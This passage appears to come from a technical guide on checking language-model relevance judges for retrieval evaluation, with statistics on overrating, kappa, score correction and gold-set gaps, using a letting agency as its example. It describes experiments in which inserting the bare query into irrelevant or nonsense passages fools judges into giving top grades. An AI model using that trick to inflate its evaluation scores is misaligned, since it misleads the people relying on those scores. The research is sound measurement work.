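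Every judge graded passages too high at least four times as often as too low. The models rarely gave an irrelevant passage the top grade. Their usual mistake was to give it one of the two middle grades, "related" or "highly relevant".

Mislabeling an irrelevant passage as "related" inflates lenient scores and can change nDCG, but it doesn't affect strict scores, which count neither label as a success. Mislabeling a passage as "highly relevant" turns a miss into a success even under strict scoring.

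A second test by Yu and colleagues comes closer to measuring how labelling errors affect strict scores. They asked the same models to label passages as either relevant or non-relevant, and compared the results with NIST's labels cut at grade 2. Between 19% and 45% of labels were too high, and between 2% and 11% were too low. Although these rates look more tolerable than those in the table, they can still make most of a judge's "relevant" labels wrong, because few passages contain an answer. In 2020, only about 146 of every 1,000 labelled passages did. At the error rates reported for Qwen, the best of the four models that year, the judge would accept 118 of those 146 and also 234 passages without an answer, so only about a third of the passages it accepted would be relevant. The same calculation for all four models and both years gives between 22% and 50%.

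Asking a model to grade a passage may be safer than asking whether it is relevant. When Yu and colleagues collected four-point grades and split them at grade 2, fewer labels were too high than when the models chose directly between "relevant" and "not relevant". This is probably because a scale with a "related" grade lets the model mark a passage as on topic without marking it as an answer.

The agency can't use these models' confidence to decide which chunks a person should check. The last two columns of the table show that confidence differed by at most four percentage points between right and wrong labels, and in 2019 Gemma was slightly more confident when it was wrong.

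The models did better when they had to choose between two passages. Yu and colleagues presented each pair twice, with the order reversed, and counted contradictory choices as a tie. Ties made up 24% to 45% of the results. When a model chose the same passage both times, it chose the one with the higher NIST grade in 85% to 93% of cases. Nearly a third of the pairs that matched one of a question's best passages with an irrelevant one still ended in a tie. Confidence did not help identify ties either, since it exceeded 0.95 for both of the contradictory choices in about three-quarters of them.

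### One sentence about goldfish

To find out what raises a label, Yu and colleagues took passages that both NIST and the model had marked non-relevant and added one sentence at the beginning. For the query "do goldfish grow", they used these three sentences:

- **Meaning without the words.** The sentence states that "orange cyprinids continue to increase in size" throughout their lives in suitable conditions. It answers the query but shares no important word with it.
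- **Words without the meaning.** The sentence states that the terms "goldfish" and "grow" appear together as an example of word grouping.
- **The query itself.** The sentence is just "do goldfish grow."

Only the first sentence should change the label, because only that one contains an answer. Most of the models raised the passage to grade 1 or 2, and rarely to 3. Grade 2 is probably right, because TREC reserves grade 3 for passages devoted to the query and the rest of this passage is about something else, although Yu and colleagues treat the missing 3s as a failure to recognise the answer. The 1s are errors, since the passage now contains an answer.

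The second sentence should not have affected the labels, but it raised them for some models. Gemma gave these passages about the same grades as passages that answered the query, while Qwen mostly kept them at 0. The bare query caused the most mislabeling. Gemma gave the top grade to most passages that began with it, while Mistral and Qwen were fairly resistant.

The same error can occur with an ordinary document collection. Suppose the software that splits the agency's page of common questions into chunks cuts it just after "How much notice must a tenant give before moving out?" One chunk then ends with the tenant's exact question, and the next begins with the answer. A judge like Gemma might well label the first chunk as the better of the two.

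Alaofi and colleagues had already found this weakness in larger models. They built nonsense passages from 100 words drawn at random from a collection of American English and inserted the query at a random point. With the plain prompt, GPT-4 gave about 26% of these passages the top grade. The prompts that asked for more than a number reduced the problem. Inserting the query into real but non-relevant passages affected most models more, although GPT-4 usually raised these passages only to grade 1. GPT-4o was among the most resistant of the nine models, especially with the nonsense passages.

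The pattern also appeared in unaltered passages. Those that GPT-4o wrongly accepted contained 81% of the query's words on average, compared with 71% for those it rightly rejected. Alaofi and colleagues found that the plain prompt produced labels that agreed well with human labels, but it was also the easiest to fool with inserted queries.

Yu and colleagues had a model shorten or expand passages without changing their meaning. The shorter versions tended to get lower grades. Expanding a passage tended to raise a low grade but sometimes reduced a high one. A judge with this bias could favour a retriever that uses longer chunks over one that uses shorter chunks.

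Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026), in *LLMs as Assessors*, doubt that shared words explain most false positives. For non-relevant Wikipedia articles that search systems had ranked in the top 100, they found correlations of only 0.26 and 0.28, in two test collections, between an article's keyword score and the probability of relevance that Llama-3.1-8B assigned to it. This result is compatible with the insertion experiments. Articles in the top 100 probably all share many words with the query, so their keyword scores vary less, which can lower the correlation. A keyword score also doesn't show whether the exact question appears in the text.

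### Newer and larger judges

The models in the overrating study are small, and more accurate ones are available in late 2026. Larger models do better but still show the bias. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* reports that, for 2019 to 2021, UMBRELA running on GPT-4o labelled about 15,000 passages non-relevant, while NIST's assessors gave that label to more than 17,000. UMBRELA labelled 3,063 passages perfectly relevant, compared with the assessors' 2,429.

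Agichtein and colleagues tested models from 2026. On the 2019 and 2020 tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 graded passages 0.11 and 0.19 higher than NIST on average, Haiku 5.5 graded them 0.17 and 0.25 higher, and Qwen-3-8B graded them 0.46 and 0.52 higher. The Claude models' smaller bias may come partly from the prompt, because they were also told how often each grade usually occurs and given a set of labelled examples. Their bias was larger on the 2021 test, at 0.34 for both models. When Sonnet received 16 NIST-graded passages for the question it was judging, its bias fell only to 0.25.

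One of Sonnet's mistakes resembles the goldfish experiment. The query is for the name of a baby nurse, and the passage gives "baby's nurse" as the meaning of the name Fatima. NIST rated the passage 0, and Sonnet rated it 2.

A small average error can also hide large errors in both directions. For the 2019 labels, Sonnet gave grade 2 or 3 to 4% of the passages that NIST had graded 0, but it gave a 0 to 24% of those with NIST's top grade. Agichtein and colleagues don't report how often Sonnet raised a related passage to an answer grade, the error that matters most for strict scoring. They report a kappa, or agreement beyond chance, of 0.51 between Sonnet and NIST when the 2021 labels are split into grades 0 and 1 versus 2 and 3.

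Saha and colleagues found that some models err the other way. Their human assessors had highlighted every relevant part of each Wikipedia article, and an article counted as relevant if any of it was highlighted. The table shows how often three models agreed with the assessors on the 2009 and 2010 collections.

| Judge | Relevant articles it accepted | Non-relevant articles from the top 100 it rejected |
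|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90%, 94% | 30%, 30% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 61%, 72% | 78%, 80% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57%, 64% | 81%, 83% |

Llama showed the familiar leniency, but the two GPT models missed more than a quarter of the relevant articles, and about 40% in one collection. They may have been strict partly because they were judging whole articles, and the assessors counted a long article as relevant if it had one useful paragraph. When Saha and colleagues asked models to copy out the relevant text, precision tended to be lower where only a small part of the article was relevant. This is a reason to label short chunks and to check the text that a judge copies as evidence. In one set of tests, the assessors had not highlighted about 38% of the text that GPT-4.1-mini copied.

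False positives were most common near the top of the ranking. GPT-4.1-mini rejected 78% of the non-relevant articles in the top 100 of the 2009 collection, but 88% of those ranked between 700 and 800. Chen and Wang (2026), in *The Price of Scale in Proactive Memory Recall*, found a similar pattern in an assistant that brings up a user's past messages without being asked. A judge, Qwen2.5-14B, read the five stored messages most similar to the current one and chose one to mention or none. When no stored message was relevant, the judge still chose one 0.3% of the time when the store held eight messages and 4% of the time when it held 2,048, because the irrelevant messages it read from a larger store were more similar to the current one. If the agency measured the error rate on randomly chosen chunks, it would therefore underestimate the rate on the chunks its retrievers return.

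### When the person is the lenient one

Each comparison above treats the human label as correct. Another experiment by Chen and Wang gives reason to be cautious about assuming this, or that models are always more lenient than people. They collected 240 cases in which the assistant had retrieved a message that didn't contain the listed answer, and mixed in 30 messages that did. A human author of the paper, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol each labelled every message as helpful, on the same topic but not useful, or unrelated.

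The person was the most lenient of the three, calling 9% to 16% of the false alarms helpful, depending on the size of the store, while the majority vote gave 3% to 12%. On the false alarms, the three annotators agreed least on the distinction that strict scoring needs, with a kappa of 0.47 for helpful versus not helpful and 0.61 for all three labels. Chen and Wang trace several disagreements to a gap in their instructions. Each conversation has a date, so a message about something that happened "today" also reveals when it happened, but the instructions didn't cover whether that counts.

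This is thin evidence about models in general. The only person involved is not a native English speaker and read with the help of a machine translation, and the items were chat messages, not passages from documents. Still, the result fits the strictness Saha and colleagues observed. The agency can't correct for leniency by assuming its judge has the same bias as Gemma or Llama.

The two models also agreed with each other (kappa 0.74) more than either agreed with the person (0.62 for Claude and 0.54 for GPT). They may have applied the instructions more consistently than the person did, or made the same mistakes. A majority vote can't show which, because two models that agree always outvote one person.

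### A retriever that shares the judge's mistakes

Shared mistakes are a bigger problem when one of the models is part of the system under test, as Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz argue in *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024). Many rerankers are language models that estimate how relevant a passage is, just as the judge does. If the reranker and the judge are the same model or close relatives, the reranker scores higher for agreeing with the judge, even when both are wrong.

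Suppose a model gives the delivery clause a 2, because it repeats the tenant's words, and gives the term clause a 1. A reranker built on this model ranks the delivery clause first and the term clause second. Another reranker, built on a different model, ranks them in the opposite order. Human annotators label the term clause as correct, so the first reranker has a strict reciprocal rank of 0.5 and the second has 1. If the first reranker's model is also the judge, it labels the delivery clause as correct, so the first reranker gets 1 and the second gets 0.5. A judge that made random mistakes would tend to lower both rerankers' scores about equally.

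In the extreme case, a reranker that sorts chunks by the judge's own grades gets an nDCG of 1 however many of those grades are wrong, because its order is the best possible one under those labels. A reranker that recognised answers better than the judge would lose points wherever it was right and the judge was wrong. Training a retriever on a model's labels and then using the same model to judge it creates the same problem.

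In an experiment by Clarke and Dietz, a model's labels favoured rerankers based on language models, according to *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods*, which Clarke co-wrote. Mohtadi and colleagues add indirect support. When they changed the judge's role on the 2020 test, the systems that changed rank most were mainly neural rankers and rerankers. This shows that these systems' scores are sensitive to the choice of judge, but not that any judge favours them.

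The effect is hard to detect in published results. Fernandes and Pereira also tested Jev as a reranker, and it raised nDCG@10 from 0.333 to 0.633 on a collection labelled by another language model and from 0.356 to 0.403 on one labelled by experts. The first collection has short web passages and the second has long legal documents, and Jev reordered 1,000 candidates for the first but only 100 for the second. These differences could account for the whole gap. Without human labels for the first collection, nobody can tell how much of the larger gain comes from Jev and the labelling model scoring passages similarly.

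### What matching system rankings can show

Supporters of model judges reasonably argue that individually unreliable labels can still put systems in nearly the right order, which is often all an evaluator needs. Researchers test this by scoring all the systems that entered a TREC track twice, once with human labels and once with a model's, and comparing the two rankings by Kendall's tau. A tau of 0.9 means that about 95% of pairs of systems are in the same order in both rankings. Rankings from two independent sets of human labels for an earlier TREC test had a tau of 0.90, so that is a reasonable target.

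| Source of the labels | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMBRELA with GPT-4o | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Similarity scores from a small embedding model | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.70 |

The first row comes from *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods*, which used a slightly different metric to compare the rankings. The other rows come from Agichtein and colleagues. Jev reached 0.90 to 0.93 on two Brazilian collections labelled by experts, even though it matched the reference grade exactly for only 53% to 65% of documents across four collections. Leniency has little effect on a ranking if it raises every system's score by a similar amount, and averaging over dozens of questions cancels many of the remaining errors.

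A high tau is weak evidence that the labels are accurate, as the last row of the table shows. Agichtein and colleagues made the labels in that row by ranking passages by similarity to the query and dividing the list into grades. Ranking by similarity can put a near miss above an answer, and these labels agreed poorly with NIST's. But they ordered the 2019 and 2020 systems nearly as well as the language models did, probably because the systems differed so much in quality that even a crude measure of topic could separate most of them.

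Rankings based on automatic labels agree much less with human-based rankings when only the best systems are compared. In Agichtein and colleagues' main method, Claude Opus 5.5 writes short programs for each question that label the passages. The ranking from these labels had a tau of 0.88 with NIST's ranking over all the 2022 systems, but only 0.24 over the ten best. They report that every automatic method they compared was less reliable among the best systems. Saha and colleagues cite another experiment in which tau fell to about 0.51 for the 20 best systems. For a developer choosing between two good retrievers, these lower figures are more relevant than agreement over 60 systems of widely varying quality.

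A judge can also rank retrievers correctly but score them inaccurately. For example, it could give two retrievers strict hit rates of 90% and 85% when the true rates are 65% and 60%. The agency needs the true rate to decide whether the assistant is ready for tenants. Whether the ranking is correct can also depend on the metric. Fernandes and Pereira note that in earlier work on Brazilian collections, model labels gave similar rankings to the reference labels for nDCG and mean reciprocal rank, but not for precision and recall at ten.

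A high tau also doesn't settle Clarke and Dietz's objection. The systems in the table date from 2019 to 2021, so none of them could have used the Claude models that judged them. UMBRELA reached a tau of 0.89 on systems from 2024, some of which could have used a model like its own, but a bias towards one system barely changes tau. If a judge ranked 60 systems perfectly except that it moved one from 20th place to first, only 19 of the 1,770 pairs would change order, and tau would still be 0.98.

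Finally, these tests use public data. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the models' training data may have included TREC's labels, which would inflate their scores. Labels for the agency's leases and letters are unlikely to be in any model's training data, so the agency can't assume that a judge with a high tau on TREC will work as well on its own chunks.

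## Checking a language-model judge and correcting for its errors

The letting agency therefore has to test its judge on its own chunks. A few hundred human labels can show which mistakes the judge makes and how much they distort the scores.

### Drawing and labelling the sample

The check has five steps:

1. Fix the judge's model version and prompt, then run it on the top chunks from every retriever.
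2. Group the chunks by retriever and by the judge's label, and draw a random sample from each group.
3. Have people label the sampled chunks without seeing the judge's labels or knowing which retriever returned them.
4. Count how often each human label coincides with each model label, in a table with three rows and three columns.
5. For each retriever, find the share of related chunks that the judge labelled answer-bearing.

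The agency should leave out any questions it used while writing the judge's prompt, because the judge will probably do better on those than on new ones.

Grouping chunks by the judge's label before sampling guarantees enough with each label, but it changes their proportions in the sample, so the counts need weights. If the judge labelled 4,000 of a retriever's chunks irrelevant and people checked 50 of them, each of the 50 counts as 80 chunks in the table. Covering different types of question also helps. Mohtadi and Demartini (2026), in *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis*, grouped similar query-passage pairs from the TREC tests of 2019 and 2020. Disagreements between models and human assessors were concentrated in some groups, most often for queries that were ambiguous, asked for definitions or concerned policies, as many tenants' questions do.

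People have to label without seeing the model's labels because they tend to adopt its suggestions. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 people marked the themes in quotes from community conversations, with or without suggestions from a model. The suggestions changed the distribution of labels, and models scored higher when evaluated against the resulting labels. People also took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, at 78 seconds per quote compared with 54 without, though an extra question about the suggestions may explain some of the difference. Choosing themes is more subjective than looking for a notice period, so the effect on the agency's labels may be smaller. If reviewers must see the model's labels, the agency can plant some wrong ones to test whether they notice, as *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests.

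### Reading the table

Farzi and Dietz (2025), in *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments*, compared labels from Llama-3-8B with NIST's for 4,412 pairs from the 2023 Deep Learning track. Merging the two answer grades in their results gives this table:

| Human label | Judge: answer-bearing | Judge: related | Judge: irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-bearing | 1,034 | 98 | 53 | 1,185 |
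| Related | 798 | 244 | 191 | 1,233 |
| Irrelevant | 814 | 409 | 771 | 1,994 |
| Total | 2,646 | 751 | 1,015 | 4,412 |

The judge wrongly labelled as answer-bearing 65% of the passages that were on topic but lacked the answer, compared with 41% of the irrelevant ones. The error rate on related passages matters most for a good retriever, because most of the wrong passages it returns are on topic. The judge labelled 60% of all passages answer-bearing, while the assessors gave that label to 27%. Yet ranking the systems by the judge's labels gave almost the same order as ranking them by NIST's, with a rank correlation of 0.99.

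### How kappa can hide the error

Evaluators often summarise such a table with Cohen's kappa, or agreement beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here the judge and the assessors agreed on 1,034 + 244 + 771 = 2,049 pairs, or 46.4%. Chance agreement is the agreement they would reach if each assigned labels at random but kept the same total for each label. We calculate it by multiplying the judge's and the assessors' shares for each label and adding the products: 0.269 × 0.600 + 0.279 × 0.170 + 0.452 × 0.230 = 0.313. Kappa is therefore (0.464 − 0.313) ÷ (1 − 0.313) = 0.22.

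Kappa counts every disagreement equally. Suppose the judge had made the opposite mistakes on related passages, labelling 191 of them answer-bearing and 798 irrelevant. It would then accept 607 fewer passages that lack an answer, a large improvement for strict scoring, but kappa would fall to 0.19. Versions of kappa that penalise larger errors more heavily don't solve this, because "related" is one step away from both of the other labels.

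It helps to compute agreement separately at the strict cut. Rahmani and colleagues report an agreement coefficient for many judges at several cuts, including these two:

| Judge | All four grades | Lenient cut | Strict cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olz-halfbin | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| RMITIR-GPT4o | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.40 |

An evaluator who looked only at the four-grade figure would choose Olz-halfbin, which agrees much less with the assessors about which passages contain an answer.

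Kappa can also be very low when nearly all passages have the same label, even if the raters agree on most of them. Mohtadi and Demartini therefore prefer Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that is more stable in such cases. But AC1 can be high even when the judge misses most of the answers. Suppose a person and a judge each mark five of 100 chunks as containing the answer, and only one chunk is on both lists. They agree on 92 of the 100 chunks. Kappa is 0.16 and AC1 is 0.91, although the judge missed four of the five chunks the person marked and wrongly accepted four others. The agency should therefore publish the table along with whichever coefficient it reports.

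### What two small checks can establish

Ren checked the judge for the maternal-health benchmark against a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, on 62 pairs of query and chunk. The two models agreed on 59 pairs at the lenient cut and 53 at the strict one. With so few pairs, the 95% interval for strict agreement runs from about 75% to 92%. The counts also don't show how many of the nine strict disagreements were chunks the judge wrongly accepted rather than wrongly rejected.

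Ren warns that the judge was checked against another model and not against clinicians, so mistakes both models made count as agreement. Ren also concludes that rankings of retrievers are stable under this judge, but agreement on 62 pairs doesn't test that.

The other check comes from *FINEXAM-10K* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of finance exam questions. An automatic labeller flagged questions that had become separated from a table or case description needed to answer them. This task differs from labelling retrieved passages, but the statistics work the same way. Lin and colleagues reviewed 90 questions by hand, 30 from each of three difficulty levels. The labeller agreed with them on 88 and flagged all 23 incomplete questions.

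Its observed recall is therefore 100%, but the 95% Wilson interval reaches down to 85.7%. When a labeller finds all n positives, the lower end of the interval is n ÷ (n + 3.84), which here is 23 ÷ 26.84 = 0.857. A labeller that misses one positive in ten could still find 23 in a row. To raise the lower end to 95%, the agency would need a judge that finds 73 out of 73 answer-bearing chunks.

The labeller's precision was 23 out of 25, or 92%. That figure doesn't apply to the full benchmark, because easy questions made up a third of the sample but nearly two-thirds of the benchmark, and few easy questions are incomplete. With fewer true positives, the same rate of false alarms would lower precision. The agency's weights correct for this kind of difference.

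### When the errors favour one retriever

Suppose Systems X and Y each return 30 answer-bearing chunks in every 100, so they have the same strict precision. Of the other 70 chunks, X returns 60 related and 10 irrelevant, while Y returns 20 related and 50 irrelevant. The judge accepts 95% of answer-bearing chunks, but also 30% of related chunks and 2% of irrelevant ones.

| True label | Accepted from X | Accepted from Y |
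|---|---|---|
| Answer-bearing | 30 × 0.95 = 28.5 | 30 × 0.95 = 28.5 |
| Related | 60 × 0.30 = 18.0 | 20 × 0.30 = 6.0 |
| Irrelevant | 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 | 50 × 0.02 = 1.0 |
| Total | 46.7 | 35.5 |

The judge's labels give X a lead of 11.2 points when it has none. The judge applies the same standard to both systems, but X benefits because it returns more near misses. The judge's overall accuracy, 86% across the 200 chunks, does not reveal this bias. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) explains that bias in a comparison comes from the difference between the errors in the two groups, not from the accuracy of the pooled labels. Epidemiologists have long known this problem from medical tests that work better on some groups than on others.

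### Correcting a score with known error rates

Let p be the true share of answer-bearing chunks, c the share of them that the judge accepts, and f the share of all other chunks that it wrongly accepts. The judge's reported share is then:

reported share = c × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (reported share − f) ÷ (c − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language-model judges. For X, f is 18.2 ÷ 70 = 0.26, and for Y it is 7 ÷ 70 = 0.10. The corrected shares are:

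- X: (0.467 − 0.26) ÷ (0.95 − 0.26) = 0.207 ÷ 0.69 = 0.30
- Y: (0.355 − 0.10) ÷ (0.95 − 0.10) = 0.255 ÷ 0.85 = 0.30

To save labels, the agency might estimate one f for both retrievers. Pooling their chunks gives 25.2 ÷ 140 = 0.18, and the corrected shares become:

- X: (0.467 − 0.18) ÷ 0.77 = 0.373
- Y: (0.355 − 0.18) ÷ 0.77 = 0.227

The correction has increased the false lead from 11.2 points to 14.5, because subtracting the same number from both scores leaves the gap unchanged and dividing by 0.77 then enlarges it. The divisor, c − f, is called Youden's J and is smaller for worse judges. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, proves the general result that a correction borrowed from another system divides the error caused by unequal rates by J.

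The same problem has reversed a comparison on real data. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions, with Mistral Large as the judge. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind. Applying a shared correction to both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge's J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's.

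A shared correction can mislead even when J appears similar for both systems. On mathematics questions, Fiedler found no statistically clear difference in J between two nearly tied models, yet the shared correction widened a false gap between them from 4.6 points to 8.9.

Li tested the shortcut on 20 pairs of successive coding agents. Reusing the judge's error rates on the older version for the newer one raised the error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Some of that increase may be noise, because the division also magnifies sampling error in the estimated rates. Li also points out that regularly rerunning a judge on a fixed set of labelled examples, a common form of monitoring, can show whether the judge has changed but not whether a new system's output is harder to judge.

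In the example with X and Y, the agency could also use one set of human labels for both systems, because the judge's error rates are the same for both once we separate related chunks from irrelevant ones. With the full three-by-three table of rates and the judge's counts for each label, the agency could solve for all three true shares, and it would get 30% for both systems. But this would fail if X's related chunks were closer to real answers than Y's and the judge mislabeled them more often. A reranker may well have that effect, so the agency still needs a human-labeled sample from each retriever.

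The correction also applies only to averages such as strict precision. It doesn't identify which chunks have wrong labels, so it can't by itself correct hit rate or reciprocal rank, which depend on where the errors fall in each list.

### Comparing the remedies

The agency may also try to improve the judge's labels or combine them with human labels. The table shows what each method would need, not counting the sample used to check the judge, for 500 questions with up to 30 chunks each, or up to 15,000 chunks.

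| Method | Model calls | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Split the rubric into four criteria | 75,000 (five per chunk) | None |
| Take a vote of nine judges | 135,000 (nine per chunk) | None |
| Train a classifier for each question | None | At least 32,000 (64 per question) |
| Send doubtful chunks to people | 15,000 | A small set for calibration, plus the doubtful chunks |
| Correct the average with a human sample | 15,000 | Every top-k chunk for perhaps 30 to 100 questions |

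Running even nine judges might now add only a few hundred dollars in model calls, so most of the expense is human labour.

**Splitting the rubric.** Farzi and Dietz had a model grade each passage separately for exactness, coverage, topicality and contextual fit, then combine the grades into a label. With Llama-3-8B, this took about 5.4 times as long as the UMBRELA prompt. The method still overrated passages. It produced the labels for the 4,412 pairs in the table above, of which 1,009 were wrong by at least two grades, and 92% of those were too high.

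One likely reason is that, under the final prompt, a passage should get a 2 if the model would use any of the passage's information in an answer, and a related passage can easily meet that condition. Removing exactness, the criterion closest to answer containment, barely changed the ranking of systems. Separate criteria still help show why a judge accepted a chunk, as long as the agency bases its strict label on the answer criterion alone.

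**Voting.** Judges from different model families don't make independent mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, that makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes (9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39)). The majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On another dataset, the majority was right 77.7% of the time and the best judge 84.2%.

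*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly found that ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Neither experiment used retrieval labels, but voting seems unlikely to fix a leniency that most judges share towards related passages. A vote may still beat a judge chosen at random, but once the agency has a human sample, it can identify the best judge and use it instead. It should prefer a judge from a different model family than its reranker, to reduce the risk that both make the same mistakes.

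**A classifier for each question.** Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues (*Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs*, 2025) trained a separate small ranking model on each question's human labels, so that each model learned one assessor's standard for that question. With 64 to 256 labels per question, the models' agreement with NIST was 0.81 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.32 to 0.58 for prompted language models.

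This is the best label agreement among these methods, but the comparison may overstate the classifiers' advantage. Gienapp and colleagues measured agreement on the complete label set, which may include passages used to train the classifiers. The 2020 test they used has only about 211 labelled passages per question on average, so the larger training sets would have left few new passages to test on. The prompted models were given at most eight labelled examples.

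The method doesn't suit the agency's test, because it needs 64 labels per question, more than the 30 chunks the agency has to label. It better suits a small set of questions that an organisation will reuse for years as new retrievers bring in new passages. The classifier should never be part of a retriever under test, because it was trained on that test's labels.

**Sending doubtful cases to people.** Saha and colleagues describe a method from *LLM-Assisted Relevance Assessments* (2024) that uses a few human labels to calibrate a model's scores, then sends low-confidence cases to people. This saves labour if the judge is less confident when it is wrong. The small models tested for overrating were almost as confident when wrong as when right, and calibration can't separate right labels from wrong ones that have the same score.

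Using other models to find doubtful cases can also miss errors, because the models may make the same mistakes as the judge. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median of three language models matched another judge's wrong answer in 73 of the 84 cases where that judge was confidently wrong. DREAM also relies on disagreement between models, but lets them debate before a person steps in.

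The agency could instead have people check every chunk the judge accepts, regardless of the judge's confidence. In the example, this would remove all the false acceptances and leave 28.5 chunks for each system. The comparison would be fair, although both scores would be slightly low because of the answers the judge missed. People would have to check about 82 of the 200 chunks, with some rejected ones mixed in so that they couldn't infer the judge's label.

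**Combining human and model labels.** Prediction-powered inference uses a human sample to correct the judge's average without estimating c and f. In its simplest form:

corrected score = judge's average on all questions + (human average − judge's average on the labelled questions)

Suppose the judge gives X an average strict precision of 46.7% over 500 questions. People have also labelled the whole top ten for 50 of those questions, where the average is 48% by the judge's labels and 31% by the human ones. The corrected score is 46.7 + (31 − 48) = 29.7%. A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge less weight when its labels don't follow the human ones closely. If the two sets of labels are unrelated, the estimate relies only on the human sample.

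Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, tested this on the precision of the top four results for shopping queries. With 30 human-labelled queries alone, the standard error was 4.45 points. Adding labels from Claude 3 Sonnet for 60,000 queries reduced it to 3.50 and cost $946. The gain was modest, since about 49 human-labelled queries alone would have given the same standard error. Divekar found that 3,000 model-labelled queries worked almost as well as 60,000, which should cut the cost to about $50.

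In a live shopping system, the method used 100 human labels and 8,400 model judgments to rank three versions, and a test with customers confirmed the order. The uncorrected model labels could not separate the versions. The result is encouraging, though a random guess would order three versions correctly one time in six.

The human-labelled questions must come from the same mix as the other questions, so last year's sample may not work after tenants start asking about something new. Divekar validated the method only for precision. In principle, the agency can apply the same formula to hit rate or reciprocal rank if people label all of the top k chunks for each sampled question, not just scattered ones.

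To compare two retrievers, people should label both lists for the same questions, and the agency should apply the correction to the difference between the two scores. The judge's labels may then add little precision. Li found that adding them narrowed the interval for such a comparison by only 5% when people had labelled 80 tasks. Two similar systems mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, so the judge has few differences to detect. If people can label both lists for 80 questions, the agency could choose between the retrievers using those labels alone and lose little precision.

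## Auditing the gold set for missing and wrong entries

Most scoring counts unlabelled chunks as irrelevant, even if they answer the question. The letting agency's scores therefore depend both on accurate labels and on whether its gold list includes every chunk that answers a question, and only those chunks.

Suppose the list for the question about the notice period has two entries. One is the term clause. The other is a clause that gives tenants 60 days to report a fault, which someone added after searching the collection for "60 days". The guidance letter that tells tenants to allow 60 days is not on the list. Three retrievers each return one chunk:

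| Chunk returned | Has the answer? | On the list? | Score given | Score deserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term clause | Yes | Yes | Hit | Hit |
| Guidance letter | Yes | No | Miss | Hit |
| Fault-reporting clause | No | Yes | Hit | Miss |

The missing entry costs one retriever a hit that it earned, and the wrong entry gives another full credit for a chunk about repairs.

### Gold recall and gold-set completeness

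Gold recall is the share of gold-set passages that a retriever returns. Gold-set completeness measures the gold set itself, as the share of all answer-bearing passages in the collection that it includes. The two are easy to confuse because people often call both "recall".

Suppose a collection has 300 answer-bearing passages, and the gold set lists 200 of them and has no wrong entries. The gold set's completeness is 200 ÷ 300 = 0.67. A retriever that returns 180 of the listed passages has a gold recall of 180 ÷ 200 = 0.90. Its true recall could be as low as 180 ÷ 300 = 0.60, if it returned none of the 100 unlisted passages, or as high as 280 ÷ 300 = 0.93, if it returned all of them. Multiplying gold recall by completeness gives only the lower figure.

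### Where the gaps come from

Evaluators usually label only a pool, the merged top results of several retrievers. This is fair to those retrievers, because evaluators have labeled all their top results, but a retriever tested later may return good passages that nobody has labeled.

*Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) measures this effect by leaving out one family of retrievers at a time and treating as non-relevant the documents that only that family had found. On TREC-COVID, a collection of biomedical papers, 10 pairs of systems swapped places, and a system lost up to 0.055 in nDCG@10. Eight pairs swapped on FiQA, a set of finance questions, and none did on Natural Questions, where different families had found mostly the same documents. The paper recommends judging the new documents whenever a new system is added to the test.

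Some lists have gaps from the start because of how the questions were written. When a model writes a question from one chunk, as in Ren's maternal-health benchmark, only that chunk is known to be correct. The question also tends to follow the chunk's wording, and Ren warns that this gives embedding models an artificial advantage over keyword search in finding the chunk.

Other gaps come from passages close to the listed one. Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, looked for such gaps in RECOR, a benchmark of conversations about subjects such as law, drones and biology. They ran four retrievers of increasing strength and took the cases where the top five documents included no gold document. A judge model, phi-4, then decided whether those five documents supported the core of the reference answer. The judge found support in 28% of these apparent misses for the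 weakest retriever, and in 45%, 68% and 72% for the other three, in order of strength. As a retriever improves, a larger share of its apparent misses are gaps in the gold set.

A lenient judge could produce the same pattern, so Kochergin and Konovalov checked it in other ways. Some apparent misses contained a nearly word-for-word copy of a gold document, which can be recognised without a judge. These copies appeared in 1.6% of the weakest retriever's apparent misses and 16.4% of the second strongest's. Kochergin and Konovalov also gave the documents from three of the retrievers to a small reader, Qwen3-4B. It correctly answered 62% to 67% of the questions where phi-4 had found an answer in the documents, 23% to 30% where phi-4 had found none, and 1% when given no documents.

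For the second strongest retriever, they traced each unlisted answer to the document that best supported it:

| Where the unlisted answer was | Share |
|---|---|
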